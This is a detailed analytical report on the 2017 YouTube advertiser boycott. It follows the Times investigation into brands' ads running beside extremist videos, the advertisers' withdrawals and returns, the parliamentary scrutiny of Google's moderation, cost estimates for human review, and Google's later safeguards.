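Sleeping Giants, an anonymous Twitter campaign that began in November 2016, asked people who saw an advertisement on Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, to send the advertiser a screenshot. Its volunteers looked at the pages where advertisements ran, which agencies seldom did. By March 2017 more than 1,200 companies had withdrawn their advertising from Breitbart, according to Chapman (2017), in *UK Government pulls all its ads from YouTube*, and many of them had not known that it ran there. Chapman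 does not credit the campaign with the total. Withdrawing could be difficult. AdExchanger's *Rounding Up The Industry Coverage Of Google's Brand Safety Fiasco* recounts that the retailer Nordstrom had put Breitbart on its blocklist but had to admit that some of its advertisements might still appear there.

### 9 February

On 9 February 2017 the issue reached a newspaper's front page for the first time, as the advertising executive Wade (2017) noted in *Brands 'funding' terrorism is a wake-up call to stop buying audiences*. Reporters at The Times, led by Alexi Mostrous, its head of investigations, had clicked on extremist videos and websites and noted which advertisements appeared. The examples came from both YouTube and the open web:

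| Advertiser | Where its advertisement ran |
|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz, Jaguar, Netflix | A YouTube video showing the Islamic State flag, with a song praising jihad |
| Marie Curie (a hospice charity), Argos | A YouTube video for Combat 18, a violent pro-Nazi group |
| Sony | An antisemitic YouTube video |
| An authorised Nissan dealer | The official YouTube pages of two British far-right parties |
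| Waitrose, the Victoria and Albert Museum | The website of Britain First, another far-right party |
| John Lewis, Dropbox, Disney | A website with lectures by a preacher whom Britain had banned |

The Islamic State video had more than 115,000 views, according to *Car companies among brands funding terror through online adverts* (2017), a sister title's version for motorists. Secondary accounts differ on details. Campaign Asia's *Brands accused of funding terror groups through online ads* names the Mercedes A-Class, while The Times's inside pages and its sister title name the E-Class.

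The view count does not show how many people saw the Mercedes advertisement. The paper explained that the software tracked people around the web, so someone who visited the Mercedes site in February might see its advertisement on a hate site in April. Another viewer of the same video could have seen another brand's advertisement, or none.

The estimates of what extremists earned are rough. Travel Weekly, in an account close to the front-page article, gives $7.60 for every 1,000 views, and the sister title gives £6. The inside pages give a range of $5 to $8 per 1,000 "clicks or views", with 55 percent of the revenue going to the uploader and 45 percent to Google. It is unclear whether the $7.60 is the uploader's share or the amount before the split. For 115,000 views, the uploader would earn about $870 if it is the uploader's share and about $480 if it is the amount before the split. Both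 figures assume that every view carried an advertisement.

The accounts also differ on the total, giving "thousands of pounds a month" in the motoring version and tens of thousands in Travel Weekly. At £6 per 1,000, earning £10,000 a month would require about 1.7 million paid views a month. Some extremist videos had passed a million views, but only over the whole time they had been online. In at least one case, the Combat 18 video, the uploader received nothing because the payment went to the owner of the song that played over it.

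Anyone with an email address could post a video, but an uploader who wanted a share of the advertising revenue had to apply for Google's approval through AdSense, which took from a few days to a few weeks. This was a human, or at least deliberate, check on the uploader, but it happened only once and did not cover each video added later.

Several advertisers had also taken precautions. Mercedes used approved and non-approved lists and filter tools. Jaguar Land Rover had lists of "clean" sites, outside verification technology and checks on surrounding content. Honda had a blocklist, and maintained that Honda UK had neither placed nor paid for the advertisements.

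The companies' first responses were limited. Mercedes asked its agencies to review their lists. Jaguar Land Rover stopped all its digital advertising in Britain, as did Sandals Resorts, but the carmaker soon resumed with new safeguards, according to MediaPost's *Major Brands Decide To Not Fund Jihad*. Thomson Reuters suspended part of its programmatic advertising, The Baron's *Thomson Reuters halts digital ads after 'funding terrorism' report* (2017) reported on 15 February. No large group of advertisers followed them for the next month.

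### Nine days in March

The Guardian announced on 16 March that it had stopped all advertising through Google. Its own advertisements had appeared beside videos by American white nationalists and a preacher whom Britain had banned.

The next day The Times published new findings that government advertisements had appeared beside homophobic and antisemitic videos. Its headline, listed in *A timeline of the YouTube brand safety debacle* (Manafy, 2017), was about taxpayers funding extremism. The government suspended its YouTube advertising and called Google's executives to the Cabinet Office, according to Reuters' *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017). Its campaigns on the site had included military recruitment and blood donation. *UK government, advertisers pull YouTube ads* (Degun, 2017) reports that Transport for London, the Financial Conduct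 Authority, Channel 4 and L'Oréal also withdrew.

The British arm of Havas, a French group that buys advertising for many companies, also suspended its clients' spending. This added more companies to the withdrawal than any single advertiser's decision did.

On 20 March, the day Google apologised, representatives of Marks & Spencer, HSBC, RBS, McDonald's and the BBC confirmed to Reuters that they had stopped advertising (*Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco*, 2017). Tesco, Vodafone and Barclays were still reviewing their policies. By the next morning, more than 250 companies had withdrawn, including Tesco, Volkswagen and Toyota, as Mostrous reported in *Global brands shun Google over row over extremist content* (2017). Volkswagen's advertisements had run on an Islamist preacher's channel, and Toyota's on videos by a homophobic preacher. Sky, British Airways and Microsoft were investigating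 but continued to advertise.

The figure of 250 exaggerates how many companies made their own decision. Many were Havas clients, according to AdExchanger, and the other large agency groups, including WPP, Publicis and Omnicom, were still buying from Google. Digiday's *'More of a blip'* describes many of the British brands as small. Mostrous put the value of the accounts at more than £50 million a year. At the exchange rate The Times had used in February, that is about $62 million, or 0.8 percent of the $7.8 billion Google earned in Britain in 2016.

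The withdrawal reached the United States on 22 March, when AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson suspended spending. Johnson & Johnson had spent $2.4 billion on advertising the year before, according to *J&J, Verizon and AT&T join brands to suspend YouTube advertising* (Gwynn, 2017). The Wall Street Journal then found that Google's software was still placing brands' ads on five videos with racist content, and contacted the companies concerned. On 24 March PepsiCo, Walmart and Starbucks confirmed that they had also suspended advertising (AP, 2017). General Motors and FX Networks made similar announcements that day.

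It is unclear why these reports moved advertisers when those of 2016 had not. AdExchanger suggested that Britain's heated politics after the Brexit vote contributed, and pointed out that buyers could use the affair to bargain with Google. Industry contacts who spoke to analysts at BMO, a bank, similarly thought that advertisers were sincerely worried but also saw a chance to bargain before the spring season of advance sales. These explanations fit the timing, but so does the simpler one that other companies had to explain why they were staying after a government and a large agency left within a day of each other.

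### What the companies stopped buying

The word "boycott" covered several decisions, because Google sold advertising beside its search results, on YouTube, and on more than two million outside websites in its display network. Few companies gave up search advertisements, which could not appear on an extremist video. AdExchanger repeats a Business Insider story about a marketer who told Google to cancel everything, including search, then called back a few hours later to restore the search advertisements.

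Communicate's *General Motors, Walmart, Pepsico and FX Networks also suspend Google ads* and the other reports of that week give the scope of each suspension. MediaRadar, a company that tracks advertising, later checked what several American brands had done:

| Company | What it suspended in March | What trackers saw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FX Networks | All Google advertising | No figures |
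| PepsiCo | Everything except search | Stopped on YouTube in April |
| AT&T | Everything except search | Stopped in April; some joint advertisements later |
| Walmart | Everything except search | Continued on Google Preferred channels |
| Starbucks | YouTube | Stopped in April |
| Johnson & Johnson | YouTube, worldwide | Continued on Google Preferred channels in April |
| General Motors | "Targeted ads" on YouTube | Moved to YouTube's home page |

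General Motors' advertisement on the home page was consistent with the wording of its statement, since it did not accompany any particular video. According to Krizelman (2017), in *Did angry advertisers really boycott YouTube?*, Johnson & Johnson did pause in late March and was advertising again in April. That month it told CNN, in a report carried by Seattle Medium, that it had resumed in "a number of select countries". Walmart's advertising is harder to reconcile with its announcement that it had begun removing everything except search ads.

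Verizon's position is also unclear. According to HispanicAd's *Google Controversy Escalates as AT&T, Verizon Pull Ads* (2017), the Journal reported that Verizon had suspended all its programmatic buying, a wider step than leaving Google. But MediaRadar found Verizon still advertising on YouTube "unabated". A possible explanation, according to Digiday, is that the later advertisements for Verizon, AT&T and Walmart were joint ones featuring Apple or the film service Vudu, so the three companies may not have controlled where they ran.

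MediaRadar's data cover only the United States. Krizelman, its chief executive, wrote that more national brands were appearing on Google Preferred, the programme that sold YouTube's most popular channels, but the company's own summary shows about 5 percent fewer advertisers there in April. Both can be true if large brands joined while smaller ones left. A shift of national brands to Google Preferred is still plausible, because the popular channels were the nearest thing YouTube had to an inclusion list.

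### Who found the placements, and how long they had run

Journalists found most of the important placements. Many of the companies learned of them only by reading The Times, according to MoneyWeek's *The crisis in internet advertising*. Marie Curie told the paper it was "absolutely not" aware of its advertisements, and L'Oréal said it was "unaware" and "horrified". Verizon said it had discovered its own advertisements on "non-sanctioned websites" (*AT&T, Verizon join Google ad boycott*, 2017), but it said so on 22 March, after the British reports.

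The reporters had an advantage over the agencies because they started from the videos. A reporter could open a Combat 18 video and see which advertisement loaded, which took a few minutes. An agency started from its own campaign and a placement report that might list thousands of sites and channels. Its staff could have checked videos the same way, but nobody was paying them to look for extremist ones.

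Verification companies could do little for advertisers on YouTube. DoubleVerify's chief executive, Wayne Gattinella, said Google had not allowed the company's blocking tags on YouTube or the display network, so DoubleVerify could not stop a customer's advertisement there as it could on more than 600 other systems, according to AdExchanger. Gattinella had a commercial interest in blocking tags, but advertisers already knew they could not use them on YouTube.

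The newspapers also had an interest, since News Corp owned both The Times and the Journal and its papers competed with Google for advertising. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, issued a statement on Havas's decision the same day. This interest may help explain why the papers pursued the story, but it gives little reason to doubt that the ads appeared where the papers said they did. The advertisers accepted the reports, and Google apologised and began removing videos.

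It is less certain how long the placements had gone on. The Mercedes E-Class made its debut at the Detroit motor show about a year before the investigation, so its advertisement cannot have been on the Islamic State video for much longer than a year. Advertisements had run beside extreme content on YouTube "for years", according to Digiday's *Big brand pullouts will have had limited impact on YouTube*, and AdExchanger considered the problem almost as old as automated buying. The reports of 2015 and 2016 support both accounts. The Journal's five videos show that the placements continued after Google's apology.

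### The effect on Google's revenue

Investors reacted mildly. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 4 percent in the week after the March reports. Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, lowered his rating of the stock from "buy" to "hold" and his target price from $970 to $950.

Analysts' estimates of the lost revenue ranged widely. Nomura Instinet put the possible loss at $750 million (Ingram 2017, *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million*). Wieser suggested about $1 billion a year but admitted "it's all guess work". RBC Capital Markets left its forecast unchanged, and its analyst Mark Mahaney expected the boycott to cut Alphabet's revenue, after payments to partners, by 2 percent at most. That revenue was $73.5 billion in 2016, so a 2 percent cut would be about $1.5 billion.

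Alphabet (2018) reported revenue of $110.9 billion for 2017, up 23 percent. YouTube's share remained secret until February 2020, when Alphabet disclosed that its advertising had brought in $8.15 billion in 2017. The forecasts compare with those results as follows:

| Estimated loss | Share of Alphabet's 2017 revenue | Share of YouTube's 2017 advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $750 million (Nomura Instinet) | 0.7% | 9% |
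| $1 billion (Pivotal) | 0.9% | 12% |
| $1.5 billion (RBC's ceiling) | 1.3% | 18% |

A loss of $750 million would have been serious for YouTube but almost invisible in its parent company's accounts. Without that loss, Alphabet's revenue would have grown by nearly 24 percent instead of 23. Wieser had predicted this in the spring, telling Digiday that "we will never see it in Google's numbers".

Alphabet's later disclosure does not show whether the withdrawal slowed the growth of YouTube's advertising revenue in 2017, because it gave no figure for 2016. The research firm eMarketer had estimated $5.6 billion for 2016, but that cannot be compared directly with Alphabet's figures, which include payments to partners that eMarketer deducted. YouTube's advertising revenue grew by 37 percent in 2018 and 36 percent in 2019, so any damage did not last.

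The quarterly results suggest that the boycott had a small effect. Alphabet's revenue rose 22 percent to $24.75 billion in the first quarter of 2017, according to AdExchanger's *Alphabet Beats Earnings As Investors Question CEO About YouTube Brand Safety*. Most large brands left in the last two weeks of that quarter, so its results could hardly have shown much. The second quarter was the better test, and Business Insider observed that analysts did not ask about the boycott on that quarter's results call.

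Pathmatics, another tracking firm, estimated that American spending on YouTube was higher in May 2017 than a year earlier. Spending fell in April and May from its March level, but it had done the same in 2016. Pathmatics could not track much of the advertising inside mobile apps, where people watch a great deal of YouTube, so its trend is more useful than its totals. Contracts may also have delayed the boycott's effect on spending, because many YouTube deals were advance commitments, while a buyer could change an AdWords campaign within minutes.

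The auction limited the damage because other bidders bought the impressions the departing brands gave up. Suppose three advertisers bid CPMs of $6.00, $5.90 and $5.85 in a second-price auction with a one-cent increment. The first wins and pays $5.91. If it leaves, the second wins and pays $5.86, so the seller loses five cents per thousand impressions rather than the whole sale.

Yeliza Centeio, a buyer at the agency CTP Boston, found that her bids won about 8 percent more impressions on YouTube after the late-March departures. She suspected that prices had changed by only a few pennies, and the gain disappeared after about three weeks. This is one agency's experience, but it fits the tracking data. When an advertiser left YouTube, another company wanted the impression at nearly the same price, whereas a newspaper that lost an advertiser might have a page it couldn't sell.

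### When the advertisers returned

Some brands returned within weeks. Digiday found that six of 13 brands that had joined the boycott had run advertisements on YouTube in the United States in the previous month, including the three with joint advertisements. Nestlé confirmed that it was restarting its purchases. Tubefilter (2017) reported that Verizon stayed away until August, when it hired Integral Ad Science to check its placements. By December most of the advertisers that had paused had returned, according to Google's president for the Americas, Allan Thygesen, in Axios' *Google* (2017). Google did not publish a list, so nobody outside the company could verify the claim.

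AT&T returned in January 2019 after almost two years away, according to *AT&T ads returning to YouTube, two years after pulling back over content* (Dang, 2019). Procter & Gamble returned in April 2018 but advertised only on videos it had reviewed and approved, on about 10,000 channels, down from some three million, according to Tubefilter's *P&G Resumes YouTube Spend After 13-Month Boycott* (2018). At ten minutes a channel and $15 an hour, an initial look at 10,000 channels would cost about $25,000, and an initial look at all three million would cost $7.5 million.

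## The dispute over what had failed (spring 2017)

Google apologised for the placements but maintained that they were rare. Its critics blamed its reliance on complaints, the agencies that bought the space, or the advertisers.

### "Pennies not pounds"

On 17 March 2017, the day the British government suspended its YouTube advertising, Google's managing director in Britain published a defence, *Improving our brand safety controls* (Harris, 2017). Harris wrote that in the previous year the company had kept advertisements off more than 300 million YouTube videos and removed over 100,000 publishers from AdSense, and that advertisements ran beside content that broke its rules in only "a very small percentage of cases". Software must have made most of the decisions about videos, because if the videos averaged ten minutes, watching them all would have occupied about 17,000 people for eight hours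 every day for a year.

Three days later, Matt Brittin, who ran Google in Europe, apologised to an advertising conference. He said the advertisers he had spoken to had generally found "a handful of impressions, and pennies not pounds", according to the edited transcript, *Why Google Europe chief Matt Brittin is sorry about extremist content* (2017).

This is believable for a single advertiser, since a pound buys about 170 views at the £6 per 1,000 that The Times's sister title reported in February. It is harder to believe for the more popular videos. If all 115,000 views of the Islamic State video had carried an advertisement, and no advertiser had spent more than a pound, about 690 advertisers would have had to share them. Brittin may have been right, because many views probably carried no advertisement and he was describing only the companies he had talked to. But sums that were trivial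 to each advertiser could still add up for the person who posted the video.

Harris did not put a number on his "very small percentage", and he was counting only advertisements beside content that broke Google's rules. Peter Barron, a Google vice president for communications, had told MPs on 14 March that some of the videos in The Times's investigation broke YouTube's hosting rules, some broke only the stricter advertising rules, and some broke neither (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2017). Harris's percentage excluded advertisements on videos that broke neither set of rules, even if the advertiser objected to the placement. Part of the dispute was therefore about what the rules allowed, and better detection would not have settled that part.

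### Controls that advertisers did not use

Brittin also said that some of the affected advertisers had not fully used the available controls. Harris mentioned two, which excluded topics and categories of site, and Barron told the MPs that advertisers could choose not to appear beside political speech. On this view, a company that wanted the widest possible audience and left those settings alone had accepted some of the risk.

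Some people outside Google agreed. Rowntree (2017), *It's True, Brand Safety is a Huge Issue*, an article about the first Times report, quotes Julia Smith of the marketing technology company Impact Radius, who said that some advertisers were "sidestepping these key processes". It also quotes a consultant, Ryan Kangisser, whose clients had been phoning him to ask how this could have happened when they had tracking in place. Mercedes, Jaguar Land Rover and Honda had also used lists or filters, but their advertisements still ran beside extremist videos.

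An exclusion also worked only if Google had labelled the video correctly. If its software had filed the Islamic State song under music, an ad from a car maker that excluded politics would still have appeared beside it. Brittin accepted part of the criticism. He said that if the controls were too complex, "that's our problem", and that Google was considering safer default settings. Defaults matter most to small advertisers, because many of them never change the settings.

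### Waiting for a complaint

The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee thought Google relied on other people to find extremist videos. The committee had opened an inquiry into hate crime in July 2016, after the murder of the MP Jo Cox, and it questioned Barron alongside representatives of Facebook and Twitter. Yvette Cooper, who chaired the committee, asked why YouTube had carried a video of National Action, a neo-Nazi group that Britain had banned as a terrorist organisation, until her committee complained about it.

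Barron said that YouTube worked by "notice and takedown", in which users flagged videos and staff reviewed them, removing any that broke the rules. When Cooper asked whether Google ever searched for National Action itself, he said no. He justified this by citing the European Union's e-commerce directive, under which a website is not liable for illegal material its users post as long as it removes the material once it knows about it. The directive does not forbid a company to search, but it gives the company a reason not to, since the company becomes liable for any illegal material it finds and doesn't remove.

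Cooper's best point was that there were few banned organisations. If Google had kept a list of 100 names and paid people $15 an hour to search for each one for ten minutes a day, the work would have taken about 17 hours and cost $250 a day. Such searches miss any video with a harmless title, but the committee reported that it could still find National Action material simply by searching for the group's name.

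Google removed some content without waiting for complaints. Barron said it had removed 92 million videos in 2015, or about 252,000 a day. YouTube was receiving about 200,000 flags a day in 2017, and that number was growing by 25 percent a year, so in 2015 it probably removed more videos than it received flags. Closing an account can remove many videos at once, and Barron said that software found spam and abusive accounts automatically. He also said that since the American election Google had examined more than 500 websites for misrepresenting themselves, many of them fake news sites, and had acted against more than 300. Nusrat Ghani, a Conservative MP, asked why it had not examined 500 sites for hate crime in the same way. Barron replied that Google also tried to cut off money to terrorist and hate sites.

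The committee published its report on 1 May 2017 and concluded that the biggest companies were "shamefully far" from doing enough, according to Wilkins's *Parliamentary Home Affairs Committee report on abuse, hate, and extremism online* (2017). The MPs were also disappointed that Google used its technology to identify illegal or extreme content only to help advertisers, and not to remove it. The Home Office's *The Government Response to the Fourteenth Report from the Home Affairs Select Committee* (2017) reprints the passage. If the MPs were right, Google was waiting for complaints before it removed videos but not before it withheld advertisements. In that case, the advertisers' problem was that Google's software had missed some videos or that its rules allowed them.

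The committee also asked why Google could find copyrighted material automatically but could not do the same with extremist material. The comparison is fair for copies, because software can match a new upload against a stored copy of a banned film. Barron said that Google was joining other companies in a shared database for this purpose. Matching works less well for a film that nobody has seen before, because there is no stored copy. Barron also said that the revenue from the video on The Times's front page was tied to its music and had not gone to the uploader. Recognising the song did not help Google judge whether the pictures were suitable to advertise beside.

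Barron defended leaving offensive videos up mainly on grounds of free expression. He made this argument about a video by David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan. Barron called the video antisemitic and "deeply offensive", but Google's lawyers and policy staff had decided to keep it. Free expression is some reason to let people watch a lawful video, but it is no reason for Google to sell advertisements on it. Google already treated these as separate decisions, since it had stricter rules for advertising.

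### Agencies, audiences and opportunism

The Times put some of the blame on agencies. Rowntree reports that it cited leaked documents indicating that one of the six largest agencies drew 40 percent of its advertising income in 2015 from hidden kickbacks and "other income". A spokesman for ISBA, which represents British advertisers, said there was a suspicion that agencies' profits, rather than better results for clients, were driving the growth of programmatic trading. An agency that adds a mark-up to automated buying earns more when clients spend more of their budgets on it, and a short inclusion list limits how much the agency can buy.

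Rowntree thought this was a distraction. Advertisers had knowingly chosen a method that reached likely customers cheaply, and she expected that at least one of the hundreds of organisations involved had run its own campaigns without an agency. Nobody published a count, but if in-house buyers had the same problem, the agencies' mark-ups cannot be the whole cause. Kangisser suggested a different incentive, which fits the events better. He said agencies do not want to show clients reports suggesting that their advertisements ran somewhere fraudulent. Even an agency that made an honest profit on a campaign could therefore have reason not to check the pages listed at the bottom of the placement report.

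The advertising executive Wade called the February report a wake-up call to "stop buying audiences". Software that follows people from site to site can put a Mercedes advertisement on an Islamic State video, but an advertiser can buy an audience and still restrict where its advertisements appear. The advertisers had largely left Google to decide where their advertisements appeared, and Google had told them that the space it sold was safe for advertising.

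Other executives thought the withdrawal was insincere. More than a dozen spoke to Business Insider at the conference where Brittin apologised, and some called the boycott "opportunism", according to B&T's *Is The YouTube Boycott Merely A Case Of Good Old Fashioned Google Bashing?* Opportunism may explain why some companies left in March, but not why their advertisements had been on the videos. One marketer whose advertisement had run on an objectionable video complained that Google's approach was to "monetise first, moderate later".

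### Was the auction too fast?

The short deadline explains less about YouTube than about the open web, because companies bidding for YouTube space did not wait for messages from an outside exchange.

Mohan (2015), in *Focusing investments to improve buying on YouTube*, announced that Google would stop selling YouTube space through its DoubleClick Ad Exchange at the end of that year. Outside demand-side platforms (DSPs) would then have no programmatic access, and buyers would have to use AdWords or Google's own DSP, DoubleClick Bid Manager (Flood, 2015, *Google to Prevent Non-Google DSPs from Buying YouTube Inventory*). Google's sales staff also sold space directly, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Tech Insiders Fear Google Tilts the Advantage Further in Its Favor*. Most YouTube advertising had never been on the exchange. Mohan put TrueView, the skippable format, at 85 percent of the advertisements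 that played with videos, and the exchange had never offered it, according to MarTech's *YouTube Ads Won't Be Sold Through AdX Next Year, Google Says*.

Under this arrangement in 2017, Google hosted the video, supplied the bidding software and ran the auction. It had to choose an advertisement quickly, because viewers expect a video to start at once, but it could judge the video beforehand. If it decided that a video should carry no advertisements, it could store that decision for the auction software to read almost instantly. It must have been doing something like this for the 300 million videos that Harris mentioned.

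There was usually time for someone to check a video. The Islamic State video had more than 115,000 views when The Times reported on it. If Google had held back advertisements until someone checked the video, and had started the check at 1,000 views, the decision could have covered up to 99 percent of the views. The actual share would depend on how quickly the views came in, since a video can spread faster than a reviewer can get to it.

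Outside bidders did compete for space on websites, and they had to meet the auction deadline. But most of the sites in the February report belonged to known groups or preachers, and someone could have reviewed them when their owners applied to carry advertisements. Brittin said that thousands of sites joined AdSense every day. If the number was 5,000 and each site took ten minutes to review, the work would require about 104 people on eight-hour shifts and cost $12,500 a day in wages. Reviewing sites at that stage would have missed any that changed after approval, but the length of the auction would not have limited the time available for review.

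### What checking would have cost

Brittin and Harris both pointed out that users uploaded 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Nick Pickles of Twitter told the committee that companies would never be able to check everything before it appeared, and that "there may well be no internet platforms" if Parliament insisted on it. The arithmetic supports him. At 400 hours a minute, a day's uploads come to

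400 × 60 × 24 = 576,000 hours,

which would take 72,000 people watching for eight hours each. At $15 an hour the wages would be $8.6 million a day, or about $3.15 billion a year.

But advertisers needed Google to check only the videos that carried their advertisements. Google has not published how much of YouTube earned money in early 2017, so the second row below is based on an assumption. The third row uses the three million channels on which Procter & Gamble's advertisements had appeared before the company withdrew. The last column compares the wages with YouTube's 2017 advertising revenue of $8.15 billion.

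| What people check | Hours a day | People on eight-hour shifts | Wages a year | Share of YouTube's advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every upload, in full | 576,000 | 72,000 | $3.15 billion | 39% |
| A tenth of the uploaded hours, in full | 57,600 | 7,200 | $315 million | 3.9% |
| Three million channels, ten minutes a month each | 16,400 | 2,050 | $90 million | 1.1% |

If Google kept 45 percent of that revenue, the full check would have taken about 86 percent of its share, and the monthly channel check about 2.5 percent. Managers, offices and training might double these costs. Barron told the MPs that Google had already committed thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars to enforcement, though he would not give exact numbers. The channel check would therefore have been a large but conceivable addition to that work.

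The sums for a single video are similar. Barron accepted $7.60 per 1,000 views as a reasonable estimate of what an uploader earned. If that was 55 percent of the total, Google kept about $6.20. Google's share would cover the $2.50 cost of checking a ten-minute video after about 400 views with advertisements.

Checking videos before they can earn money has drawbacks. News clips may find most of their audience on the first day, so waiting for approval would deprive the news organisation of that income. Brittin warned against ruling out politics or war altogether, because journalists and documentary makers legitimately earned money from those subjects. Google could have avoided some of the delay by trusting established channels and checking new ones, but an approved channel can later upload a recruitment film. Reviewers also disagree and make mistakes, and if they had applied Google's 2017 rules,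 they would have approved objectionable videos that did not break them.

### What the 98 percent covered

Google cited the speed of its reviews as evidence that its existing system worked. Barron said that YouTube received about 200,000 flags a day and reviewed about 98 percent of them within 24 hours, and Brittin repeated the percentage in his apology. At five minutes a flag, the work would occupy about 2,080 people on eight-hour shifts, nearly the same number as the monthly check of three million channels. The real number was probably lower, because several people often flag the same video. Merrick (2017) reported 200,000 videos in *Google condemned by MPs after refusing to ban anti-Semitic YouTube video*, but Barron had said flags. Pickles recalled a Google representative saying at an earlier hearing that the most reported video on YouTube was by Justin Bieber.

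The other 2 percent, 4,000 flags a day or nearly 1.5 million a year, waited longer than 24 hours. A bigger problem is that the 24 hours began only when somebody reported a video. People who look for an Islamic State song are often sympathisers with little reason to report it, so a video could carry advertisements for months before anyone did. The 98 percent figure did not include that delay.

The percentage also did not measure whether reviewers made the right decision. Barron once told the MPs that Google was removing content within 24 hours in 98 percent of cases, but elsewhere in the hearing he said "reviewed", as Brittin did, and a reviewer can decide to leave a video up. Many flags were mistaken. Barron said the police unit that reported terrorist videos was around 80 percent accurate and ordinary users were less so. Even if users had matched the police, 40,000 flags a day would have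 been wrong. He also mentioned German tests, announced the same day, in which Google had removed around 90 percent of the illegal material reported to it. That is better evidence than the speed of review, but it still covers only what people reported.

The committee kept testing the system. In September 2017 PoliticsHome's *Yvette Cooper slams YouTube over failure to take down extremist videos* reported that 121 flagged extremist videos were still live, including one reported on 12 July. Cooper told the Commons that by March 2018 the committee had raised the same National Action video with YouTube seven times in a year (Parallel Parliament, *Yvette Cooper*, 2018). Google then said that its systems had flagged the group's material but its reviewers had wrongly decided to keep it, according to BBC News' *Google blames National Action failure on YouTube reviewers*. Those mistakes would have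 counted towards the 98 percent if the reviewers had made them within a day.

Flagging was also a poor way to protect advertisers. Viewers used the menu beside a video to report which of YouTube's guidelines it might break, and most would not have known that advertising had separate rules. Advertisers cared most about the placement but were usually not watching.

### Who had a reason to pay

The deadline did not prevent Google from checking videos, and cost ruled out only the most ambitious checks. Before March 2017, Google lacked a financial reason to do more. It would have borne the whole cost of a stricter system, while a misplaced advertisement cost it at most a refund of a few pence. Each advertiser or agency, meanwhile, would have had to pay for checks that also benefited every other buyer on YouTube.

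Even the withdrawal did not clearly make the monthly channel check worth its cost. The British accounts that Mostrous counted were worth about $62 million a year, less than the $90 million the check would have cost. Nomura Instinet estimated a loss of $750 million, about eight times the cost of the check, but no such loss appeared in Alphabet's results. Google's executives could not have known this in March, and they may have worried more about a larger withdrawal than about the money they actually lost.

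The committee wanted to change the incentive by law. It proposed fines for companies that failed to remove illegal content within a strict time limit, and suggested that they help fund the police unit that searched for it, much as football clubs pay for policing at their grounds. These proposals would not have covered lawful videos that advertisers found repellent. The government replied in December 2017 that it would explore the funding suggestions and consider giving regulators the power to fine if the companies did not comply voluntarily. By then Google had tightened its rules on which channels could earn money.

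## What Google changed on YouTube, and the failures that followed (2017–2019)

Google announced its first remedies on 21 March 2017, the day after Brittin's apology. Schindler (2017), in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, promised safer default settings, exclusions that cover a whole account, reports on individual videos, faster handling of complaints, and more reviewers and software. By January 2018 Google had also set conditions that channels had to meet before they could earn money, and had promised to review its most popular channels by hand. The measures put human judgement at different points:

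| Measure | What people do before the advertisement runs | What people do after it has run |
|---|---|---|
| Safer default settings | Google defines what campaigns exclude unless the advertiser opts in | Nothing further |
| Account-wide exclusions | The advertiser lists unwanted sites and channels once for all its campaigns | The advertiser adds others as it finds them |
| Video-level reports | Nothing | The advertiser reads which videos carried its advertisements |
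| Faster complaints | Nothing | Google's staff look at the placement |
| Trained classifiers | Reviewers label sample videos, and software applies the pattern to others | Reviewers check disputed decisions |
| Channel thresholds with review | Google examines the channel once | Google can expel the channel |
| Manual review of Google Preferred | Reviewers check the videos | Nothing further |

### Defaults, reports and complaints

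Under the new default settings, ads ran on a narrower range of videos unless the advertiser opted in to a broader one. This remedy took the least work, because a single decision at Google covered every campaign that used the defaults, but it still relied on software to recognise which videos were "potentially objectionable". MarTech's *After ad boycotts, Google promises new reporting & review processes* pointed out that Google had not yet said which categories the default would exclude. It also interpreted the promise to take a "tougher stance" on hateful content as stricter enforcement of an existing policy.

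Account-wide exclusions cut the number of entries an agency needed to exclude 25 channels across 40 campaigns from 1,000 to 25. The agency was also less likely to forget an entry, but it still had to find the channels first.

The video-level reports let agencies check where their ads had run, but checking every video took many hours of paid work. Suppose a campaign buys 100 million impressions at a CPM of $2, for a total of $200,000, and each video carries 500 of them. The report would have 200,000 rows. Reading each title for ten seconds would take about 556 hours and cost about $8,300 at $15 an hour, or 4 percent of the price of the ad space.

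Schindler said Google would soon resolve complaints from advertisers in "less than a few hours". As with the 24-hour reviews, that time was counted only from when a complaint was made. If nobody complains for a month, cutting the response from 24 hours to three shortens the time the advertisement stays on the video by only 3 percent.

### Software trained by reviewers

According to eWEEK, by early April 2017 Google's new machine-learning tools had marked about five times as many videos unsafe for advertising as before. The tools were classifiers, programs that learn from examples people have labelled and then estimate how closely a new video resembles them. AdExchanger's *Google Responds To YouTube Brand Safety Woes* (2017) relays a New York Times report that large teams of people also reviewed the videos the software flagged as questionable, though Google would not say how large the teams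 were.

The fivefold increase in marked videos included some that Google would previously have accepted, because it had tightened its enforcement at the same time. The increase therefore does not show that the software had become five times better at finding bad videos. Google also gave no figure for harmless videos marked by mistake.

Google trained classifiers on human reviewers' decisions so that it could apply their judgement to every new upload. In December 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Wojcicki, wrote in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* that staff had reviewed nearly 2 million videos for violent extremism since June, partly to train the software. At five minutes a video, that would take about 167,000 hours, or 160 people working for six months, and cost $2.5 million in wages at $15 an hour. The reviewers never saw the new uploads, so the software could misjudge any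 video unlike the ones they had labelled.

Wojcicki also reported that software had flagged 98 percent of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism, and that YouTube was taking down nearly 70 percent of such content within eight hours of upload. The second figure was more useful than the one Barron had given MPs because it measured time from upload rather than from when someone reported the video. Neither figure shows how much Google missed. If Google removed 500 of 1,000 extremist videos, and software had flagged 490 of those 500, the share would be 98 percent but half the videos would remain. YouTube's first enforcement report has the same limitation. Meyer (2018), in *AI Is Now YouTube's Biggest Weapon Against the Spread of Offensive Videos*, reported that machines had flagged more than 83 percent of the roughly 8 million videos the site removed in the last quarter of 2017.

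Google also tightened its advertising rules, which some of the videos in The Times's investigation had not broken. In June, according to MarTech's *Google's path to tackling YouTube brand safety problems*, Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, announced that videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content would go behind a warning and carry no advertisements, even if they did not break the hate speech policy.

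### Ten thousand views

YouTube (2017) announced in April that it would not run advertisements on channels in its Partner Program, through which creators earn advertising revenue, until they reached 10,000 lifetime views. It also said that in a few weeks it would start reviewing new applicants' activity against its policies once their channels reached that number.

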